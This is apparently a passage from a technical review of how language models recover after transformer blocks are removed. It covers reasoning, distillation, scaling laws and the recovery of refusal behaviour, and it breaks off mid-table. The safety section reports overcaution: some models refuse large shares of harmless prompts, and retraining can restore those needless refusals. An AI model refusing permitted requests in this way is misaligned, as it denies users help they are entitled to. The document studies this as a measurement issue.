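Many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better when allowed to reason for longer, which researchers call test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested how losing only one, two or three blocks affects this scaling. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks, and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 long worked solutions. They removed blocks by Block Influence or from the end (keeping the final block), or merged them using Yang and colleagues' method.

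The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), and AIME24 (30 problems from a hard American school competition). Each model had between 512 and 8,192 tokens for thinking.

Without retraining, the pruned Qwen3-8B kept most of the benefit of longer thinking after losing one block, but lost most of it after losing two. Averaged over the three ways of shortening the model, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 35% with the smallest thinking budget to 45% with the largest when one block was missing, but only from 8% to 15% when two were missing. The s1.1 model was more fragile and deteriorated markedly after losing a single block. In the matching experiment on Qwen3-8B, MMLU scores declined only gradually while AIME24 scores approached zero with a tenth of the blocks removed, so loss of MMLU-style knowledge was not the issue.

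Wang and colleagues drew up to 32 solutions to each AIME24 problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. Drawing more solutions helped, but models missing two or more blocks still scored far below the unpruned model.

They then retrained the shortened models on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 solutions worked best and greatly improved the models missing two or three blocks. The retrained models still performed well below the originals, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew.

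How much returns depends heavily on the cut. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B after LoRA training on the 1,000 solutions.

| Cut | GPQA Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| One block, Block Influence | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| One block, merged | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| One block, from the end | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| Two blocks, Block Influence | 37.4% | 20.0% |
| Two blocks, merged | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Two blocks, from the end | 48.4% | 56.7% |

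With two blocks removed from near the end, the retrained model also solved 93.4% of MATH500, so losing two blocks does not always ruin long reasoning. These figures are optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the best of five learning rates for each test using the score on that test. They are also noisy, since AIME24 accuracy for the cut in the last row was 26.7% at one learning rate and 56.7% at the next higher one, a difference of nine problems. On s1.1, removing blocks from the end was usually the worst choice.

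Repetition is the easiest fault to repair by training. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% after removing one block chosen by Block Influence, and to 100% after removing two. After full fine-tuning, at most 3% of answers looped, fewer than in the original model, but the lost accuracy had not returned.

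One AIME24 problem asks for the smallest prime $p$ whose square divides $n^4 + 1$ for some $n$, and then for the smallest $m$ such that $p^2$ divides $m^4 + 1$. The prime is 17 and the answer is 110. The pruned s1.1 found 17 and then kept repeating one sentence about it. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a tidy argument that chose 11 as the prime and gave 5 as the answer, although it had just calculated that $5^4 + 1$ leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11.

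Fine-tuning also mostly restored the visible habits of careful reasoning. In s1.1's AIME24 answers, an automated judge counted about 2.2 checks of earlier work per solution before pruning, 0.9 after removing one block chosen by Block Influence, and 2.3 after fine-tuning. Backtracking also fell and then recovered. Breaking a problem into smaller goals recovered less, falling from 5.0 to 2.4 instances per solution and then rising to 4.1. The fine-tuned models often checked and backtracked at least as much as the originals, although Wang and colleagues interpret these counts as a lasting loss of self-correction. The models evidently resumed checking their work but remained worse at finding mistakes than before pruning.

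They also report that fine-tuning fails to restore the variety of the answers, as measured by Self-BLEU. That claim is doubtful because, across both models and all the cuts, the fine-tuned versions ended up with nearly the same score, between 0.73 and 0.79, even where pruning had made the text more varied than before. The training solutions probably set that level. Fine-tuning the unpruned models on the same solutions would test this, and would also show whether some of the lost accuracy comes from imitating other models' reasoning.

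Changing the sampling settings didn't help. With one block removed, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 48%, and the strongest penalty on repeated tokens lowered that to 12%. Mathematical arguments have to repeat symbols, so the penalty would probably hurt an undamaged model too.

### Models trained to reason

In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Ding and colleagues who merge blocks, removed more blocks and used better recovery data. They compared two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One follows instructions and answers directly. The other writes out long reasoning first, and they made it by fine-tuning on OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning examples. They removed a fifth of each model, or about six of its 32 blocks, using four different scoring rules, then retrained each model with LoRA on the data that had given it its skills.

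| Tests | Model | Unpruned | After removal and retraining | Average decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven classification tests | Instruction | 74.2 | 64.5 to 69.0 | 10% |
| Five generation tests | Instruction | 62.4 | 37.8 to 56.1 | 23% |
| Five reasoning tests | Reasoning | 35.7 | 19.9 to 20.5 | 44% |

The gap between classification and generation narrows after correcting for chance. Random guessing would average about 36% on the classification tests, and subtracting that from the scores turns the 10% decline into about 20%, close to the figure for generation. The reasoning tests still show a clearly larger decline, but they used a different model, so the difference could reflect harder tests, a more fragile model, or both.

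The instruction model recovered surprisingly well on code. With blocks chosen by the Taylor rule, its HumanEval+ score fell from 77.5% to 73.4%, so it kept 95% of its original score. A problem counts as solved here if any of ten attempts succeeds, which is much more forgiving than allowing one attempt. Even so, the result shows that losing blocks does not always lead to poor recovery on code.

The reasoning model lost the largest share of its score on the hardest tests. It kept 68% to 74% of its score on MATH-500, the competition set that Wang and colleagues also used. On AIME 2024, it went from solving six of 30 problems to solving one or none, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of demanding programming problems, its score fell from 10% to at most 3%. With 40% of the model removed, its MATH-500 accuracy was below 5% under every rule.

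Long reasoning seems to be sensitive to the loss of parameters in general, whether or not whole blocks are removed. Ding and colleagues tested two width-pruning methods, which shrink the blocks but keep all of them. With a fifth of the parameters removed, these methods lost 50% on the reasoning tests, slightly more than block removal. The only hint that depth matters more came from heavier cuts. With 40% of the parameters removed, width pruning lost 78% and block removal lost 85%, but nearly all of that difference came from one of the two width-pruning methods.

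The choice of recovery data made a larger difference than any of this. With a fifth of its blocks removed by Block Influence, the reasoning model scored 80.7% on GSM8K after retraining on OpenThoughts, and between 32% and 48% after retraining on Alpaca, C4 or two other text collections. The model had first learned to write out its reasoning from OpenThoughts, so retraining on it partly repeated the original training. Most published models come without their training data, so an engineer who prunes one has to use a substitute, such as answers written by the unpruned model.

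## Can billions of tokens of retraining close the gap?

Training on tens of billions of tokens recovers far more capability than a short healing run, especially in heavily cut models. General text alone, however, did not restore mathematical ability to a Llama model that had lost half its blocks. Further training on mathematics, code and instructions raised that model's GSM8K score to 85% of its instruction-tuned parent's, but its score on one programming test was still less than 60% of the parent's.

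### LoRA against continued pretraining

In an early comparison of the two methods, Kim and colleagues shortened Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B, to four sizes and retrained each with either LoRA or continued pretraining. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense. The unpruned model averages 65.9%, and guessing would average about 36%.

| Blocks removed | LoRA | Continued pretraining | Tokens of continued pretraining |
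|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 32 | 60.7% | 61.5% | 37 billion |
| 15 of 32 | 47.0% | 57.1% | 74 billion |
| 20 of 32 | 40.1% | 55.0% | 150 billion |
| 26 of 32 | 37.1% | 49.2% | 271 billion |

With six blocks removed, six days of continued pretraining on eight GPUs gained less than a point over about two hours of LoRA on one GPU. But with 15 removed, chance-corrected retention is 37% after LoRA and 71% after continued pretraining. With 26 removed, the LoRA model scores close to chance, while the model given continued pretraining retains 45%.

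LoRA becomes less effective gradually as more blocks are removed. When Kim and colleagues removed 11 of LLaMA-7B's 32 blocks and retrained it with LoRA, the model kept about 64% of its original margin over random guessing, which is between the first two rows of the table. They recommend continued pretraining when a cut removes more than about 40% of the parameters.

The LoRA runs made two passes over 50,000 Alpaca examples, while continued pretraining updated every weight on billions of tokens of general text. The table therefore can't separate the effect of LoRA itself from that of its small dataset. More data might have helped LoRA somewhat, but Gromov and colleagues trained with QLoRA on hundreds of millions of tokens, and their heavily cut models still did no better than guessing on MMLU. Adding a LoRA run on Alpaca after continued pretraining raised the most lightly cut model from 61.5%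 to 63.1% and hardly changed the others.

Recovery looks much more complete when measured by perplexity. On WikiText-2, the model without 20 of its blocks reached a perplexity of 17.1 after continued pretraining, the same as the unpruned Vicuna, although its accuracy was 11 points lower. Vicuna is a poor reference because LLaMA-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from, scores 12.6. Chat training had apparently made Vicuna worse at predicting encyclopedia text, and continued pretraining on general text reversed some of that. None of the seven accuracy tests requires the model to write mathematics or code.

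### How NVIDIA retrains a pruned model

NVIDIA has published one of the most detailed methods for retraining at this scale, and calls the resulting models Minitron. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) developed the method on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. Sreenivas and colleagues then adapted it to models whose training data they did not have, including Llama-3.1-8B. The adapted version has three steps.

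1. Adapt the teacher. The unpruned model trains on about 100 billion tokens of the new corpus, at a fifth of its original peak learning rate. A teacher that does not know the corpus guides the student less well, and this step lowered the validation loss by more than 6%. It can run at the same time as the distillation.
2. Prune. To shorten Llama, the experimenters removed blocks 16 to 31, counting from one, and kept the last. To narrow it, they ran 1,024 samples through the model, scored each neuron and embedding dimension by the size of its activations, and deleted the weakest.
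3. Distil. The pruned model trains on the same corpus to match the teacher's probabilities. The token that actually comes next plays no part in the loss.

In the second step, the ranking by loss was again misleading. Removing a scattered set of 16 blocks gave a lower loss than removing any contiguous span, but it left accuracy on WinoGrande at 50%, which is chance. Removing blocks 16 to 31 left accuracy at 59.5%, and this version stayed ahead during distillation.

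When a cut removes many blocks, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend matching some of the teacher's hidden states as well as its output. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \alpha L_{\text{hidden}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L_{\text{output}}}{L_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where $L_{\text{output}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions and $L_{\text{hidden}}$ measures how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's. Recomputing $\alpha$ during training keeps the two terms at the same size.

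Training the pruned model to match the original's hidden states as well as its outputs brings a small benefit, which depends on which blocks are paired. In one experiment, researchers removed 16 of the 32 blocks of Nemotron-4 15B and trained the rest on 1.8 billion tokens. Matching outputs alone gave a validation loss of 2.155. Also matching the hidden states at each model's third-last block lowered the loss to 2.145, and adding the word embeddings lowered it to 2.141. With the embeddings still matched, pairing the final blocks instead gave 2.180, which is worse than matching outputs alone. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the output probabilities, even for the Llama model with half its blocks removed.

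Muralidharan and colleagues also tested gradual removal at this scale. They removed 16 blocks at once from one copy of Nemotron-4, then trained it on about 30 billion tokens. They removed the blocks from another copy one at a time, with 1.8 billion tokens of distillation after each removal. The single cut gave better results on MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, even when they raised the gradual version's total to 86 billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that gradual pruning worked better for mathematics, but most of their pruning was width pruning. Removing blocks one at a time also showed that HellaSwag accuracy started falling after the first block, while MMLU held until six were missing and dropped sharply at twelve.

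### Fewer blocks or narrower blocks

Sreenivas and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B to 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. One version has 16 full-width blocks. The other keeps all 32 but has 3,072 embedding dimensions instead of 4,096, and 9,216 feed-forward neurons per block instead of 14,336. Each trained on 94 billion tokens of distillation. These are the scores before any instruction training, with retention in brackets:

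| Test | Unpruned 8B | 4B by depth | 4B by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 (90%) | 60.5 (93%) |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 (89%) | 76.1 (93%) |
| WinoGrande | 77.3 | 72.1 (93%) | 73.5 (95%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.9 | 52.6 (91%) | 55.6 (96%) |
| XLSum (news summaries) | 30.0 | 27.2 (91%) | 28.7 (96%) |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 42.3 | 30.7 (73%) | 32.4 (77%) |

The narrower model is ahead everywhere, but never by more than three points. On GSM8K the gap is of another order:

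| GSM8K | Unpruned 8B | 4B by depth | 4B by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 48.6 | 16.8 (35%) | 41.2 (85%) |
| After instruction training | 83.8 | 71.1 (85%) | 79.8 (95%) |

The first row comes from prompts with five worked examples and the second from prompts with none, so the rise from the first row to the second is only a rough comparison. Scores within each row come from the same test.

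It is unclear why depth matters so much more for GSM8K than for any other benchmark. One possible reason is that a model with half as many blocks can carry out fewer sequential operations before it produces each token. This would fit the arithmetic errors described earlier, but code should then have suffered too, and the two versions are less than two points apart on MBPP. The narrower model also has smaller vocabulary tables, which leaves 3.7 billion parameters in its blocks, compared with 3.5 billion in the shallower model's, but this difference is very unlikely to account for the 24-point gap.

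NVIDIA's other results also favour narrowing a model over removing its blocks. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, a narrowed Nemotron-4 with 7.7 billion parameters had a loss of 2.049, while a shortened one had a loss of 2.155 despite being larger, at 9.4 billion parameters. A model cut in both ways had a lower loss than the narrowed one right after pruning, but a higher loss within about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining. When Muralidharan and colleagues searched for the best 8B and 4B designs, they allowed 29 to 32 blocks, and both models they released have all 32. They limit their advice to models of up to 15 billion parameters.

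Narrowing a model can also reduce its capability. The 4B model made from Nemotron-4 has all its parent's blocks but only about a quarter of the weights. It kept 88% of the parent's MMLU score but only 50% of its GSM8K score (24.1 against 48.5). The 8B model, cut by about half, scored 51.3 on GSM8K, slightly above the parent. Heavy compression, whether by removing blocks or narrowing them, can therefore lower math scores more than multiple-choice scores.

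Depth pruning gives the larger speedup. With NVIDIA's inference software, the shortened Llama handled 2.7 times as many requests per second as the original, and the narrower one 1.8 times as many. Part of both gains came from running 64 requests at once on the small models and 32 on the large one. Kim and colleagues found that narrowing could slow a model down when it handled one request at a time. LLaMA-7B produced 54 tokens per second, a version narrowed by a fifth produced 43, and a version shortened by a fifth produced 66. After LoRA, the two pruned versions were nearly equal in accuracy. An engineer who needs a certain speed rather than a certain size could keep more blocks than these equal-size comparisons allow.

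### The shortened Llama, tested again

Shrestha and colleagues checked their findings on the shortened Llama because they know of no other public model that combines the removal of many blocks with distillation on this scale. The version NVIDIA released had been distilled on 94 billion tokens but not instruction-trained. The researchers fine-tuned it on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts, as they had done with their own pruned models.

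It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as retentions of 49.2% and 34.3%. The GSM8K retention implies a denominator of 48.6%, the score of the base Llama before instruction training. Relative to the 79.3% they measured for the instruction-tuned Llama, it would be only 30%. Neither score is quite the right reference for a base model later trained on a modest amount of instruction data.

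Simple arithmetic also remained substantially worse than the base model's after the distillation and fine-tuning. On the single-digit problems described earlier, the unpruned base model was right 58% of the time, and removing half the blocks had lowered that to 13%. The retrained model's programs still contained syntax and logic errors.

However, the same shortened model scored 71.1% on GSM8K after further training at NVIDIA. Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and finished with two rounds of preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge this result and treat their own test as only suggestive. The shortened Llama differs from their other pruned models in how many blocks are missing, how NVIDIA chose them, the training data and the order of the training stages.

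The distance between 23.9% and 71.1% shows that 94 billion tokens of distillation had not exhausted what a 16-block model could learn. It is harder to say how much of the rise is recovery. The unpruned base model never went through NVIDIA's instruction training, which might have lifted it above 83.8%. Nobody has published the arithmetic test on the finished model, so it may still be weak at sums that GSM8K does not happen to need. The other tests after instruction training are mixed:

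| After instruction training | Unpruned 8B | 4B by depth | 4B by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 80.4 | 66.8 | 79.5 |
| Function calling | 44.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 |

The shortened model kept only 59% of the parent's HumanEval score and the narrower one 65%, even though both had trained specifically on code. Both scored higher than the parent on function calling, which must be partly due to NVIDIA's data. The shortened model is slightly ahead of the narrower one on MMLU, so width pruning is not better on every benchmark after this training.

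Other results on the same 8B Llama suggest that the number of retraining tokens matters less than how many blocks are removed and what the data contains. With eight blocks removed, Shrestha and colleagues' own version reached 60.1% on GSM8K after about 90,000 prompts. With 16 removed, the best of Jansen and colleagues' models reached 33.2% after at most 655 million tokens, compared with 23.9% after 94 billion. Both groups had an advantage over NVIDIA, however, because they started from a Llama that already scored 70% or more, while NVIDIA started from the base model.

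### Predicting the loss from the token budget

How much retraining is worth paying for? Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, fitted a formula for the loss of a pruned model during recovery training. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who devised the linear patch.) It reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{N_0}\right)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N_C}{N_0^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_C}{D^{\beta}} + E\right)$$

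where

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the pruned model's next-token loss after training, and $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the unpruned model's loss;
- $\rho$ is the pruning rate, the share of the model removed;
- $N_0$ is the number of parameters before pruning;
- $D$ is the number of recovery tokens;
- $N_C$, $D_C$, $E$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are constants fitted to the measurements.

The expression in brackets is the Chinchilla scaling law, a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and training data. The factors in front scale it by how much of the model was removed and how large it was originally.

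For Llama-3 models with blocks removed, the fit gives a negative exponent, $\gamma = -1.08$, so the extra loss $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}_0$ grows as $\rho^{1.08}$ and is zero when nothing is removed. Doubling $\rho$ slightly more than doubles the extra loss.

The most important constant for a training budget is $\beta = 0.23$, which sets how quickly the term $D_C/D^{\beta}$ shrinks with more data. Ten times as many tokens reduce this term to 59% of its size, since $10^{-0.23} \approx 0.59$, and halving it takes about 20 times as many. The other two terms in the bracket don't shrink with more data. For block removal, both are positive in the constants fitted for Llama and for Qwen, so by this formula no amount of data would bring the loss all the way back to $\mathcal{L}_0$.

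That last inference applies the formula well beyond the range it was tested on. Chen and colleagues fitted it to six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, cut by 15% to 35% and retrained on at most a billion tokens. They measured the fit with $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For block removal, $R^2$ was about 0.97 both when they predicted the last fifth of each training run from the rest and when they predicted heavy cuts from lighter ones. When they predicted larger models' results from smaller ones, it fell to −0.54 for Llama and −0.88 for Qwen. The predicted curves still flattened at about the right point, which Chen and colleagues consider enough for deciding when to stop training.

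Their data also include an exception to the rule that narrowing a model works better than shortening it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the parent of NVIDIA's two 4B models, removing blocks gave a lower loss than narrowing at similar pruning rates. They narrowed the model only by deleting embedding dimensions, whose importance scores were so close together in this model that the weak ones were hard to pick out. Sreenivas and colleagues also narrowed the feed-forward parts and retrained on far more data. Whether cutting depth or width works better evidently depends on how well each cut is made.

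The predicted loss leaves out most of what someone choosing a training budget wants to know. Gromov and colleagues found that loss no longer tracks test accuracy after recovery training. NVIDIA's two models lost similar shares of their MMLU scores but very different shares of their GSM8K scores. The formula has no term for the choice of training text or for distillation. $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss of an unpruned model without extra training, so the formula counts adaptation to the new text as recovery. A flat loss curve means that more of the same text will barely lower the loss, but training on different data, as NVIDIA did with mathematics, could still produce large gains.

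### Against a small model trained from scratch

*Small LLMs*, mentioned earlier for its baseline trained from random weights, gives figures for both versions of that comparison. The experimenters trained a parent on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion. They trained the baseline, a model of the same small design, once on 50 billion tokens and once on 250 billion. For the design with fewer blocks, these are the loss on web text and the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests:

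| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | 2.54 | 64.4% |
| From scratch, 50 billion tokens | 2.64 | 60.7% |
| From scratch, 250 billion tokens | 2.49 | about 66% |

Pruning is therefore better only if the parent model already exists. Otherwise, it is better to train the small model on all 250 billion tokens, which also takes less compute because a large parent needs more compute per token.

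The same experiment helps to explain the advantage of width pruning. After pruning and retraining, the narrower design reached 66.3%, two points more than the shorter one. But when both were trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, the narrower design had the higher loss, 2.70 against 2.64. It did not learn faster at that budget, so its advantage after pruning seems to come from the remaining weights preserving more of the parent model. With 250 billion tokens from scratch, the narrower design was ahead on web text, so its shape may help in longer runs.

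Muralidharan and colleagues compared ways of making a 4B model, using the same amount of compute for each. Distillation got fewer tokens because the teacher must also process each one.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Pruned from 15B | ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15B | distillation | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
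| Pruned from 15B by way of 8B | distillation | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

Inheriting the parent's weights accounts for nearly all the gain on HellaSwag but none of it on MMLU, where the pruned model did no better than guessing after ordinary training. Distillation accounts for the MMLU gain and little of the HellaSwag gain. The last row makes the two-step route look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the training of the intermediate 8B model. Sreenivas and colleagues made the missing comparison with a different parent, Mistral NeMo 12B, by distilling it into both a pruned model and a small model with random weights. The pruned one learned better. Inherited weights and a teacher's probabilities therefore each help on their own.

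Sheared LLaMA, a 2.7-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama-2-7B and retrained without distillation, shows the same difference between benchmarks. Muralidharan and colleagues report that it scores 70.8% on HellaSwag but 26.4% on MMLU, which is close to guessing. Their distilled 4B model scores 58.6% on MMLU. They also report 24.0% on GSM8K for Sheared LLaMA, which may be a mistake because it is well above the 14% they report for Llama-2-7B itself.

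The most quoted advantage of the Minitron method is that it needs 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. After retraining on 94 billion tokens, the 8B model pruned from Nemotron-4 beat Nemotron-3 8B, which NVIDIA had trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion, by 63.8% to 54.7% on MMLU and by 51.3% to 24.0% on GSM8K. But Nemotron-3 belongs to an older generation, so better data probably contributed to the improvement, and the 40-fold figure leaves out the 8 trillion tokens used to train the parent. Muralidharan and colleagues also give a fairer figure, which is that training the 15B, 8B and 4B models as a family takes 1.8 times less compute with pruning than without it.

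### Pruned models released since 2025

Developers now use pruning and distillation to produce families of models, though they usually prune other parts of the model as well as removing blocks. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a procedure called cascade distillation, in which the developers prune Mistral Small 3.1 and distil the result, first on short texts and then on long ones. They then prune again to make the next smaller model. Mistral Small 3.1 remains the teacher throughout, and each stage continues through the training data from where the last one stopped, so no text repeats.

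The pruning procedure there can remove whole blocks, embedding dimensions and feed-forward neurons. The finished models' scores therefore reflect both a mixture of cuts and a long pretraining run, so they don't measure the effect of removing blocks alone.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar staged approach to produce its smallest model, Mi:dm 2.0 Mini. Its developers first pruned the original model to about half its size, then narrowed the result further, because they worried that a student pruned directly from the large model would depend too heavily on that model's design. Both stages mostly removed embedding dimensions and feed-forward neurons. Muralidharan and colleagues' two-step result, a gain of almost five points on MMLU, supports pruning to an intermediate size first.

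Other teams have applied the approach to new languages and architectures. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies structured pruning and distillation to a Polish model. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compresses a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model in which only about 8% of the 62 layers use attention. Many of the others are Mamba layers, which keep information in a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every earlier token. The layers in such a model differ from transformer blocks, so recovery figures for ordinary transformers may not apply when those layers are deleted.

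## Do refusals and other safety behaviour come back?

Removing blocks makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Retraining can restore those refusals when the data includes harmful prompts paired with the original model's responses, but it can also restore the original model's refusals of harmless requests. The evidence is thin because only two groups appear to have measured refusal in models retrained after whole blocks were removed, and one of the two comparisons has a serious flaw.

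### Why one refusal rate is not enough

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which deletes weights to make models safer, includes a rival method under which the model gave no unsafe answers but also refused all the harmless prompts. A safety test therefore needs two rates, the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, $u$, and the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, $b$. XSTest, which Dhoka and colleagues used, has harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

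In these terms their XSTest score, the balanced score, is

$$s = \frac{u + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u - b}{2}$$

Only the difference between the two rates affects the score. If a model's refusal rate falls by 40 points on both unsafe and harmless prompts, its score stays the same. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the corrected retention is $u - b$ after retraining divided by $u - b$ in the original model.

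### Refusal in four small models

The four unpruned models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts. After block removal they refused between 29% and 51%.

The even split of one million healing tokens gave about a sixth of them to safety data, a mixture of harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, all answered by the unpruned model. After this training the four models refused roughly 75% to 99% of unsafe prompts, so refusal came back to about its original range. (Dhoka and colleagues give some of these rates directly. The others follow from the balanced scores and the rates for harmless prompts.)

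Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much the data matters. Its unpruned version refused nearly every unsafe prompt, but also half of the harmless ones.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Retention of balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | – |
| Even split, 1M tokens | about 99% | 59% | 0.96 |
| Even split, 4.48M tokens | about 98% | 52% | 1.00 |
| Damage-proportional, 1M tokens | about 68% | 9% | 1.09 |
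| Planned, no safety data, 1M tokens | 50% | 6% | 0.99 |

The models in the second and last rows have nearly the same retention, but one refuses almost everything that looks dangerous and the other answers half of the unsafe prompts. Anyone who read only the last column would conclude that safety had recovered in both.

The balanced score also affected how much safety data the damage-proportional rule allocated. Qwen kept 80% of its balanced score after block removal, so the rule treated safety as lightly damaged. Based on the damage on the test questions, it would have given safety only about 5% of the tokens. The small share worked rather well here, producing the highest balanced score in the table. But the rule was not designed to produce that outcome, and the change had little effect on the other families, which refused only one to four percentage points fewer harmless prompts than with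 the even split.

SmolLM2, like Qwen, refused less often with one version of the planned mixture than with the even split. Its refusal rate fell from 75% to 43% on unsafe prompts and from 21% to 8% on harmless ones. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but these are much larger.

Healing on harmless data may weaken refusal even if no blocks are missing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned copies of unpruned chat models, most trained with LoRA on one of five harmless datasets. Refusal weakened, but a linear classifier fitted to the original model's hidden states could still detect harmful requests from the hidden state at their last token. Fine-tuning apparently preserved this information but weakened its effect on refusal.

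Something similar could have happened to Qwen without safety data. Its 50% is near the top of the range for pruned models, so the healing run may have restored some refusals, restored none, or restored some and removed others. Training the unpruned Qwen on the same planned mixture would help separate these effects, but Dhoka and colleagues did not run that control.

Which blocks are removed may also matter. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted sections of safety-trained models into other models. In one setting, transplanting six sections produced 24 refusals of malicious prompts and 9 of harmless ones, while transplanting all seven produced 19 and 11, which is worse on both counts. The effect of a section depended on which others were already in place. The experiment only added sections, but if the same holds for removal, scores for single blocks can't be used to infer how many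 refusals are lost when several are removed.

### How a program recognizes a refusal

Dhoka and colleagues count a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 phrases. Matching phrases such as "I cannot" is the usual method in this field and takes almost no compute, but a small oversight can distort the results. Their first version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses. They corrected this and scored all the responses again, but the planner had already used the faulty scores to choose its mixtures for Llama.

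To check the corrected program, one of the experimenters labelled 240 responses by hand, 30 for each combination of model family and prompt type. The sample came from unpruned, pruned and healed models, and the labeller saw neither the model's name nor the program's decision. The two agreed on 92% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50}$$

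where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement (the 0.50 is worked back from the other two figures). Of the responses that the program called refusals, 94% were refusals, and it found 88% of all the refusals in the sample. It therefore undercounts them slightly, by about 6% overall. An error of that size cannot explain a fall from 97% to 50%.

A more basic limit is that the program only detects whether a model refused. A response to an unsafe prompt may contain no refusal phrase and still be vague, wrong or useless to a criminal, and Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether such answers were harmful. The program also counts nonsense as an answer. This matters most for models that have lost blocks and not yet been retrained, because they may sometimes fail to refuse only because they can no longer write a refusal. On harmless prompts, counting nonsense as help makes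 these models look more helpful than they are.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by sorting responses into coherent refusals, incoherent failures and coherent harmful answers. Nobody has published counts of these categories for models with blocks removed. Such counts would show how much of the recovery in refusal comes from the model regaining the ability to write coherently.

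### Recovery to what?

The unpruned model's score is a natural target for mathematics, where more correct answers are always better, but not for refusal. The unpruned Qwen refused half of the harmless prompts, so a healing run that restored this refusal rate would make the model more like the original without making it behave well.

There is a practical reason to match the original model's behaviour. A company that has tested the original, and built filters and instructions around it, can rely on that work only if the smaller model behaves the same way. *SafeStart* (2026) takes this position for a different kind of compression, in which a model with many specialized sub-networks uses fewer of them for each token. Its repair is explicitly meant to restore the original model's refusal rate, not to exceed it. By this standard, the even split is clearly the best recovery for Qwen, since after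 4.48 million tokens both rates are within about a percentage point of the original's.

Judging by good behaviour requires a decision about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a deployment receives equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, and answering an unsafe one is $c$ times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The average harm is then proportional to

$$c\,(1 - u) + b$$

Among the three one-million-token runs, the damage-proportional mixture does the least harm when $c$ is between about 0.2 and 1.6. Above 1.6, the even split is better despite its needless refusals. If harmless prompts that sound dangerous are ten times as common as unsafe ones, that threshold rises to about 16. Because the best choice differs between users, a study should report both rates for the unpruned, pruned and retrained models rather than a single score.

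Training on the original model's own responses naturally pushes the healed model to resemble the original, mistakes included. Dhoka and colleagues discarded the original's wrong mathematics answers before training but list no similar check for safety. It would be easy to test the effect of also removing the original's refusals of harmless prompts from the training data. If the healed model then refused fewer harmless prompts than the original did, the improvement would be new learning, like the structured-output score that doubled on Llama.

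### The shortened Llama and other safety tests

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) provides the other measurement after block removal and retraining. It compares NVIDIA's two 4B models with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on many safety and reliability tests. Higher scores are better except on CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | 4B by depth | 4B by width |
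|---|---|---|---|
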